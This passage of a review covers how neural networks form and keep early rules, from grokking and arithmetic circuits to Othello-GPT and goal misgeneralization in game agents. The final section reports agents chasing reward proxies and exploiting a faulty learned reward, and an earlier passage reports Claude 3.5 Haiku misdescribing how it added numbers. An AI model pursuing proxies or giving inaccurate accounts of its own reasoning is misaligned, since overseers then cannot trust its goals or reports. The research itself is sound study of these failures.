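The jump in test accuracy thus came long after the network had begun to build the algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution, whose arbitrary outputs on new sums interfere with the algorithm's answer. For thousands of epochs the network had a partly working version of the right algorithm and still gave wrong answers, much like the image classifiers that represented the bird but based their labels on the background.

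### Why the memorized answers disappear

Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, is what drives the change in this experiment. In its standard form, training minimizes

L(θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. At a minimum, the two gradients cancel, so ∇L(θ) = −αθ. As long as the network has any sizeable weights, then, some correction signal remains, however good its answers are. This undoes part of the argument from gradient starvation. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay made grokking much slower, and that without weight decay or another form of regularization their networks did not grok at all.

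Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay favours the general algorithm over memorized answers. They call a circuit, meaning a mechanism inside the network, efficient if it produces confident outputs with small parameters. When two circuits fit the training data, weight decay shifts strength to the more efficient one. Grokking follows if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. They tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorized, each with an adjustable strength. When they made the general table less efficient, it never grew. When both tables could grow equally fast, the general one helped from the start, so generalization was not delayed.

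The more sums a memorizing circuit stores, the larger its parameters must be, while the rotation algorithm can handle more sums without larger parameters. Memorization is therefore more efficient below some critical number of examples. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two effects that nobody had reported, and then found both.

To study an effect they call ungrokking, researchers took networks that had learned addition perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was below a threshold size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the threshold, as their theory predicts. The networks went back to memorizing even though they already had the addition algorithm and no example in the subset contradicted it. A second effect, semi-grokking, is a delayed rise to middling accuracy when the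 memorizing circuit and the addition circuit are about equally efficient. It was hard to produce and appeared clearly in at least 6 of 200 runs.

The theory doesn't fully explain grokking. Other researchers have seen it without weight decay, although it is then slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar preference, which would fit the earlier result that it drives linear models towards the solution with the smallest weights. They also don't know why the general circuit takes longer to learn. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) reproduced the delay without training a network by gradient descent. Their method alternates between solving for the best predictor and adjusting which combinations of inputs count as similar. The delay may therefore come more from learning suitable features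 than from the small, greedy steps that Ruthenis's argument relies on.

More recent work largely confirms this sequence. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also divides grokking in two-layer networks into three stages, with weight decay removing the frequencies that the final solution doesn't need. Kunin and colleagues derived that a simplified network learns the frequencies with the largest coefficients first.

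### A proxy is cheaper than a lookup table

Grokking shows that a network can drop an early solution that already fits its training data. But weight decay removes memorized sums unusually easily, because storing them takes large weights and the rule that replaces them is both compact and exact. It may not remove a proxy as easily, since a proxy can be more compact than the target.

In the two-input example from the section on mathematical models, a margin of 5 takes a weight of 1.67 if the network uses only the proxy and 16.7 if it uses only the target. The squared weights are 2.8 and 278, so the weight decay penalty is about a hundred times smaller for the proxy. The penalty depends only on the size of the weights, whatever the designers intended. This agrees with the planted-proxy experiments, where weight decay did not get networks to use the neglected features in Shah and colleagues'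 work or end their reliance on the proxy in Qiu and colleagues'.

More data won't necessarily help either. A network that memorizes everything needs larger weights with each new example, but one that combines a proxy with a memorized list of exceptions needs them only for new exceptions. By Varma and colleagues' reasoning, the threshold for such a network to drop its proxy should therefore depend on the number of counterexamples rather than the total number of examples. A million more photographs of cows on grass would not require larger weights for the grass rule, but storing enough photographs of cows on beaches as exceptions could require larger weights than recognizing cows. This would also explain why Puli and colleagues' linear model, with about a hundred counterexamples to store, kept its proxy despite a bias toward small weights.

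A rule tied to an upstream correlate, such as soil moisture in the greenhouse, is probably even less likely to be removed this way. It rarely fails, so training doesn't put growing pressure on it as it does on a lookup table.

The timing of the penalty can matter too. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) studied tasks in which a transformer can either memorize combinations or learn to compose simpler steps. Training settled on one solution or the other within a window of perhaps a few thousand steps near the start. With one common optimizer, weight decay in the right window worked better than constant weight decay. The effect did not appear in modular addition. On some tasks, then, a penalty applied after the window may be too late to change the network's early solution.

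### Strategies that compete and share parts

In the examples so far, the later rule was better than the one it replaced, but research on in-context learning gives examples where it was worse. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the network to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

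The network could solve this task in at least two ways. It could find the matching character in the sequence and copy the label next to it, which would work even with labels it had never seen in that role. Or it could learn which label belongs to each of the 12,800 classes and pick that label out of the sequence, regardless of the character next to it. To tell these strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the test sequences. A network that matches characters then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on stored associations gives the original.

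The network relied mainly on matching early in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and after that the stored associations dominated. The network had replaced a flexible rule with one tied to its training labels. Both strategies worked on every training sequence, so training did not favor the flexible one.

The two strategies also largely shared a second layer. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very beginning of training. The switch between strategies came from the first layer, whose components stopped passing along information about the preceding item and attended to their own position instead. The slow growth of the later strategy also helped the early one, matching. On data that only matching could solve, a new network made little progress, but it learned quickly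 when given the second layer from a network that had ended up using stored associations.

This complicates the idea that an early rule blocks a later one. Here the early rule appeared partly because the network was already building parts that both rules could use. Singh and colleagues could also make the early rule last by using an identical copy of the third character as its match in the sequence, instead of another example of its class. This made matching easier, and it also worked in a 12-layer network.

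Weight decay may have the same effect. Varma and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which in-context learning faded without weight decay but remained strong with it. They suggest that in-context learning is a general circuit and therefore more efficient when there is enough data, which would make this result another example of the mechanism behind grokking.

Other experiments have found networks moving from general rules to memorization. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), transformers trained on a moderately varied set of tasks first behaved like a predictor that generalizes to new tasks, and later like one that had memorized the training tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found the same sequence in transformers trained on data from a moderate number of random processes. Early in training, these networks were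 closest to a general rule that was simpler than the best one available, whatever the number of processes. They then passed through several strategies, each visible as a plateau in the loss. In the cases that ended in memorization, memorizing removed training error that the general rule had left, so remaining error can push a network away from a general rule as well as towards one.

### Large language models

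The networks in the classic grokking experiments train on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. A large language model trains on most of its text about once, so it has less chance to memorize first and generalize later. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

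The review does describe related findings in which, as in modular addition, a model changed internally before its behaviour changed. In one, attention patterns that track syntax formed before the model's scores on a grammar test improved. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and performance then improved rapidly.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They counted a training passage as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. Different groups of passages reached low loss at different times, and accuracy on related test questions rose later, with longer delays for harder material. The researchers call this pattern local grokking. They found no single moment when the model switched from memorizing to generalizing.

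The evidence for a delay is weaker than the name suggests. Li, Fan and Zhou grouped the test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them reliably, so the grouping partly accounts for any jump in each group's accuracy. The model may also have reached low loss on a passage before training on it, in which case the low loss already reflects generalization.

Their internal measurements avoid the first problem. OLMoE routes each input through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a set of passages had leveled off, the routes for different passages kept growing more alike. This is consistent with the model shifting from processing each passage separately to sharing computation across passages, but it doesn't identify an early rule that the model stopped using.

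In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) studied five grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase containing the contrast, and they used the model's exposure to such phrases in place of the usual split between training and test data. The model generalized late on all five phenomena. Afterwards, its internal representation of grammaticality predicted acceptability better and occupied more dimensions, whereas in modular addition, cleanup left the network with fewer active frequencies. The grammar result is good evidence of delayed learning, but not of a network discarding an earlier solution.

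Small language models can also generalize first and memorize later. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), three small transformers learned an artificial grammar over a million training steps. At first, their predictions improved equally on training strings and new grammatical strings, so they were generalizing. Later, the largest model predicted almost all the training strings better than the new ones.

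## Networks taken apart: arithmetic, board games and maps

A network's answers often fit several different rules, as with the bracket networks. Researchers can test such a network on specially chosen inputs, or they can look for the rule inside it, mostly with two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, they switch off a component by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many inputs, and see which answers get worse. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy one component's activity from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer moves towards the second input's answer. Unlike probes, these experiments show whether a component affects the output.

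### Small rules for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used both methods on four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt was an arithmetic problem with two numbers, such as "226 - 68 =", and the researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then patched one component at a time with its activity from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =".

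In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network's 32 layers then produce the answer there. To measure how much of the model's behaviour this circuit explains, Nikankin and colleagues held every other component at its average activity and calculated

F = (N(circuit) − N(∅)) / (N(model) − N(∅))

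Here N is the score the network gives the correct answer, divided by its highest score for any answer, and ∅ means that every component is held at its average. F averaged 0.96 over the four operations, so by this measure the circuit explains 96% of the model's performance, though this does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of problems right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

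Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands. Some respond to only one operand and pass that information to later layers without promoting any particular answer.

A few such rules can together identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first allows 31 numbers. Adding the second leaves 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. This combination of rules is invented, and in the real model each rule adds only a little to the scores, so many have to combine.

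An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one named rule, but its test was lenient for broad rules. A neuron matched a rule if at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most fit that rule. A rule such as "the first number is even" covers about half of all prompts, so even an unrelated neuron would come fairly close to passing.

The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on prompts where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts usually fell less. Nikankin and colleagues also removed neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. The model evidently combines rules that overlap enough for some to compensate when others are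 removed.

They also looked at why the model sometimes gets sums wrong. On average, slightly more rules applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer less total support. This may be because some rules don't respond to every number they should. For example, a rule for even numbers may miss some even numbers.

Nikankin and colleagues warn that they chose the categories after looking at neurons, so the categories reflect what people find recognisable. They also studied only models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time could more easily learn the column-by-column methods taught at school.

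### Arithmetic over the course of training

Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B's public checkpoints to test whether these rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. They examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. Neurons took on their final rules gradually. At the earlier checkpoints, neurons that already followed their final rules accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance, and rules that later faded accounted for the rest. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, and the researchers found no sign of a competing mechanism.

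This is good evidence that the rules persisted through most of training, but it doesn't cover the first 16%, which includes the phase when Pythia relied on simple word statistics. It also doesn't show that the rules kept a better method from forming.

Gradient starvation doesn't obviously explain why the heuristics persist either, because plenty of error remained. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that the fully trained Pythia-6.9B correctly adds two numbers below 100 only 77.2% of the time. Sums may be too rare in ordinary text to produce much correction. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies they learn early, but leave open whether regularization would prevent this.

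### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark's own account of addition is quite different. They looked in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B for something like the rotation method that the small network used for addition modulo 113, and found that they could describe each model's activity for a number *a* as

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …]

There is one cosine and one sine for each period *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and *C* is a matrix fitted to the model. The first entry places the number on a line, and each cosine-sine pair places it on a circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from an interpretability company, gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, position 2 on the period-5 circle, position 7 on the period-10 circle and position 17 on the period-100 circle.

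Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this representation by changing one of the numbers in a prompt and then patching in the helix fitted for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the number's real activations and 3.09 when they used a fitted polynomial with the same number of terms.

The work of adding is spread over GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle step uses identities such as

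cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

but they could not isolate that calculation in the model. They also allow that rotation may be only one of several methods in use, partly because the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that account for most of its contribution to addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each with its own period. Each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period, and represents it as a position on a circle. For 18 + 4 = 22, the combined output of the period-5 group points to 2.

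The model uses the same neurons for calendar questions. Asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but activity copied from month questions with those sums produced different numbers, so the model had not yet converted the sums to months at that point.

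In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how a larger system, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a component that acts like an addition-table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school, so asking a model is a poor way to find out which heuristics it uses.

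### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the level of description. Nikankin and colleagues studied two of the same models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, so the rules and the circles must coexist in them. Take a neuron whose activity is

cos(2π(*a* + *b* − 8)/10)

Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would label a neuron that is most active when the sum ends in 8 as a rule about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would treat it as part of a circular representation of numbers that repeats every 10. Feucht and colleagues found neurons of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and another when two even numbers give an even sum. Without these two neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers, as expected under either account.

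The disagreement is about how far the parts work as a single method. A circle with period 100 distinguishes every sum below 100, and circles with shorter periods make the result more precise, so the same procedure covers every pair of numbers with a sum in that range. A collection of unrelated rules could miss some pairs. The 28 neurons used for addition also handle months, weekdays and hours, so they look more like a compact method than a set of separate rules.

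The evidence for separate rules is stronger in other operations. On integer division and multiplication by 1.5, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did worse than a generic summary of the model's activity with the same number of dimensions. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also favours a heuristic account of its task, but notes that exact computation and heuristics may coexist in one model.

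Even where separate rules are the better description, they can be more general than the word "heuristic" suggests. The component that Lindsey and colleagues found for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 handles one small part of addition, but it applies wherever the model has reason to add, including in texts with no plus sign. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude 3.5 Haiku predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing it with the component for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

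Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The neurons that mattered most for symbolic sums overlapped with those for word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run corrected over 97% of the addition and subtraction failures.

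Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how a prompt activates the shared neurons, not from separate circuits for each format. The copying experiment supports this less strongly than the percentage suggests. A probe can already read the answer in these layers, so copying activity from a correct run may just copy the answer.

Llama-3.1-8B reuses its addition mechanism for calendar questions, though the mechanism fits them imperfectly. The model often makes mistakes when the answer passes the end of the year. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from month questions it had answered incorrectly into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. It had often added correctly, then made an error when converting the sum into a month.

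More training on the months did not replace this approach. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% when sums ran up to 96. Fine-tuning on the task sharpened the base-10 circles. Training thus improved a mechanism the model already had, which resembles the claim that early rules persist. The persistence does no harm here, because the mechanism is ordinary addition and gives the right intermediate result.

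### An Othello board built from local rules

Arithmetic is only a small part of what a language model learns, whereas a network trained on Othello has a single task with exact rules. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares and capture the opponent's discs by trapping a line of them between two of their own, so one move can change many squares. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters trained on lists of random legal moves. Its training data included neither the rules nor images of the board, but over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

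The network keeps track of the board internally. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence from earlier research. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong more than 20% of the time, while linear probes for the current player's discs, the opponent's discs and empty squares were over 99% accurate from the end of layer four. Changing the activity that these probes read also changed which moves the network predicted, so the network represents the board in the sense used here. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and describes this representation as part of an internal model of the game.

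Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the network works out the state of the board. Their best guess was that it uses many separate rules, each for one small area. For example, one neuron responds if the last move was on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It also gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers have to correct it.

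The network predicts legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal. Counting only neurons devoted to a single move, Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because moves near the edge of the board are rarely legal early in the game.

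Several readers doubted that this showed Othello-GPT had no algorithm. One compared the network to an electronic circuit that adds two numbers in a few parallel steps. Each unit in such a circuit does something trivial, but the way the units are arranged makes them an algorithm for addition. If a short description could generate all of Othello-GPT's local rules, those rules might also amount to an algorithm.

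Another reader pointed to the architecture. A player can update the board after every move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to do this one move at a time in a game that may have 60 moves. The network also can't use its finished boards from earlier moves to compute the current one, because each finished board appears only in a late layer, after the layers that would need it. Estimates that are usually right, with later corrections, may be close to the best this design allows.

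A third commenter proposed training a narrower network on a smaller but more varied set of games, to see whether it would grok and replace its local rules with a compact method. This would directly test whether the local rules are only a stage in training or its final result, but nobody in the discussion reported running the experiment.

Singh and colleagues later automated the search for rules. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the state of the board. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well, while the rest seemed to take part in more distributed computations.

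They then switched off the neurons tied to one line pattern and looked at positions where that pattern made a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of these positions, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do what their trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to recognise a legal move.

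After Singh and colleagues removed the directions that a probe used to read a square, a new probe did no better than chance. The network was less redundant in this respect, and its many local rules apparently feed a single representation of the board. *Value Formation* describes heuristics that read variables already in the world-model, but Othello-GPT uses heuristics to build such variables. Finding a bag of heuristics in a network therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks a representation of what matters for its task.

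### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked how to tell whether a network has learned a coherent map. They trained transformers on sequences of turns from Manhattan taxi routes. By the usual tests, the networks seemed to have learned the street map, since almost every turn they predicted was legal and probes could usually recover the current intersection.

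Vafa, Chen and colleagues added two tests based on a result from the theory of formal languages. If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, every continuation valid after one must be valid after the other. If they reach different intersections, some continuation should be valid after one and invalid after the other. A network with a coherent map must satisfy both conditions over long continuations. A test of single turns can miss violations because different intersections often allow the same next turn.

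The taxi networks did much worse on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one network's routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. A network trained on shortest routes also failed often when it was forced to take occasional detours, because it then had to continue from places it had reached by an unusual route.

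The variety of the training data mattered a lot. Networks trained on random walks through the city had more coherent maps and handled detours better than networks trained on efficient routes. In Othello, too, a network trained on random games did far better on the two tests than one trained on championship games. This supports Ruthenis's argument that varied training can rule out shallow solutions. Efficient routes and expert games cover only some of the possible situations, so rules that work only in those situations still produce little training error.

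A model can predict a system accurately without capturing the quantities a scientist would use to explain it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to output the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. The formula did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

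Kepler described the shapes and timing of orbits decades before Newton explained them with a force, so a network may be able to predict positions without calculating force. The force also depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's orbit reveals its acceleration but almost nothing about its mass. The experiment shows that the network did not extend what it had learned as a Newtonian physicist would, but not that it failed at the task it was given. Newton's law was the training target only if the designers wanted the network to discover it.

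Vafa, Chang and colleagues applied the same method to Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its mistakes often produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have treated boards as similar when they required the same predictions. This is compatible with the success of the probes, which are trained on many labelled examples and can detect distinctions that a network makes little use of when it learns something new. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a related gap in their bird classifiers between the information a network contains and the information it uses.

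### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent can produce a disorderly network even when its output is almost perfect. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by computing the colour at every position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others with gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

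The two kinds of network produced nearly identical images, but changing their weights had very different effects. In the Picbreeder network for the skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight tended to distort several parts of the picture at once. The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits up information that belongs together, and entangled, because it mixes information that should be separate. If large models share this problem, a model with good scores may have many partial versions of a concept instead of a single complete one.

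The comparison favours Picbreeder because its visitors chose pictures whose descendants also looked interesting, which may have selected for networks that changed in orderly ways. The network trained by gradient descent had only one picture to match, so nothing in its training rewarded keeping the mouth separate from the eyes. As with the twelve bracket strings, the data barely constrained the network's internal organisation.

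Networks trained on varied data look less fractured in some of the cases above. Othello-GPT has one representation of the board, and the Llama models reuse their addition neurons across formats. But Othello-GPT also uses a separate rule for the same pattern in each part of the board, so these findings don't refute the hypothesis. They suggest that fracturing depends on the task and the data, and that a network can compute orderly variables through a disorderly process.

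### What dissection can show about persistence

Finding a heuristic in a finished network does not show when it formed. To show that an early rule persisted and still affects behaviour, researchers would have to identify it at an early checkpoint, trace the same mechanism to the end of training, and remove it on inputs where it disagrees with the target. Nikankin and colleagues came close to the first two steps with Pythia. Their ablations used sums that the model got right, where the rules collectively agree with arithmetic, so they cannot show what happens when the rules and arithmetic conflict.

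A model may also use a shortcut alongside a better method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represents Texas as an intermediate step and then produces Austin. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas components with those for California, and the answer became Sacramento. They also found a shortcut operating in parallel with this two-step reasoning. Both give Austin, so removing one could leave the answer unchanged, even if that one would determine the answer in a case where they differed.

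The tools affect what researchers find. To trace a circuit, Lindsey and colleagues replace the model's neurons with more interpretable components that approximate them. The method does not explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, and it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applied this approach to number comparison in GPT-2, which Hanna and colleagues had already studied, and found some differences from their account.

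Simple rules are also the easiest to find. Almost any computation, even a textbook algorithm, can be divided finely enough to look like a collection of simple local steps. A long list of interpretable neurons is therefore weak evidence that no broader method organises them. Predicting which new inputs the network will get wrong would be better evidence, but most of the work on arithmetic explains performance on familiar kinds of sum.

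These studies cover tasks with short inputs and known answers, mostly in models well below the current frontier. A full explanation of a larger model is still a long way off. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. The team has moved towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Such a tool might show that a model is using a proxy on a particular input without identifying the rule behind it or when in training that rule formed.

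## Game-playing agents that pursued a proxy for the reward

Unlike a classifier, an agent playing a game acts on its surroundings, so its actions can change a proxy that in turn affects its reward, as soil moisture does in the greenhouse. This makes agents a more direct test of the argument in *Value Formation*, which is about rules for acting.

An agent's habits can create proxies, an effect that *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. Suppose an agent always walks down the same corridor and reaches the exit after ten steps. It can learn to turn after ten steps without looking for the exit. *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out that such shortcuts work only on the routes the agent usually takes, so they can fail even in the same environment if something forces the agent onto another route.

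Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the training target, even though its reward was correct in training. Shah and colleagues define it in *Goal Misgeneralization* by behaviour alone, so the agent need not represent a goal internally. They exclude agents that lose their skills, such as one that got stuck when they flipped its view upside down.

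### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

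An agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin. The agents hit the visible coin slightly more often than that, so it may have attracted them a little.

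When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further.

In the training levels, moving right leads to the reward because it brings the agent to the coin, but this depends on where the designers put the coin. The wall is merely next to the coin, and touching it earns no reward.

The agents learned both proxies. Each agent had an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which predicted future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there, and peaked when the agent was next to the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the place where the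 critic predicted the most reward. So even a critic that predicts reward correctly might not give the actor the right goal.

### Keys, shields and trees

Another of their games has a proxy that is upstream of the reward by the rules of the game. The agent collects keys and spends one to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The number of chests it can open is at most

min(keys collected, chests reached)

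The training games had twice as many chests as keys, so each extra key let the agent open another chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

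Shah and colleagues found a similar result with shields. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. A shield destroyed a monster on contact, so collecting shields helped the agent earn reward as long as there were monsters. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. In test episodes of 200 steps, they destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. They did this less than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so the proxy only partly determined their behavior. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps also experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in episodes of 200 steps.

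The short-episode agents had enough information to learn that shields had no value in themselves, since shields never earned points. But an agent that always favoured shields would have lost little reward, so training would have done little to correct it.

An agent's own behavior can also produce counterexamples to the rule it has learned. In another of their games, the agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more trees were left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement helped. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It then learned to leave the last few trees alone, and eventually to chop sustainably. The agent gave up its early rule of chopping as many trees as it could because following that rule had destroyed its reward. It could recover only because the trees always grew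 back eventually. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could die out permanently, the agent drove them extinct and could not recover.

Some proxies share a cause with the reward instead of being upstream of it. In a third case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and a partner that knew the order often went first. The hidden order determined both the partner's route and the rewards, and the agent learned to follow its partner. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards throughout. Unlike the shield and tree games, this system was not designed to show the problem.

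Some failures look similar but come from a faulty reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Its reward came from a learned model that gave credit for getting close to success, so the reward favoured staying there.

### The maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents went to that corner in new mazes too, wherever the cheese was. As in CoinRun, going there had led to the reward only because of where the designers put the cheese. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but agents still used location as a proxy unless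 the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer led exactly to the cheese.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the network trained with a region of five by five squares. They used 5,239 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, and the network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

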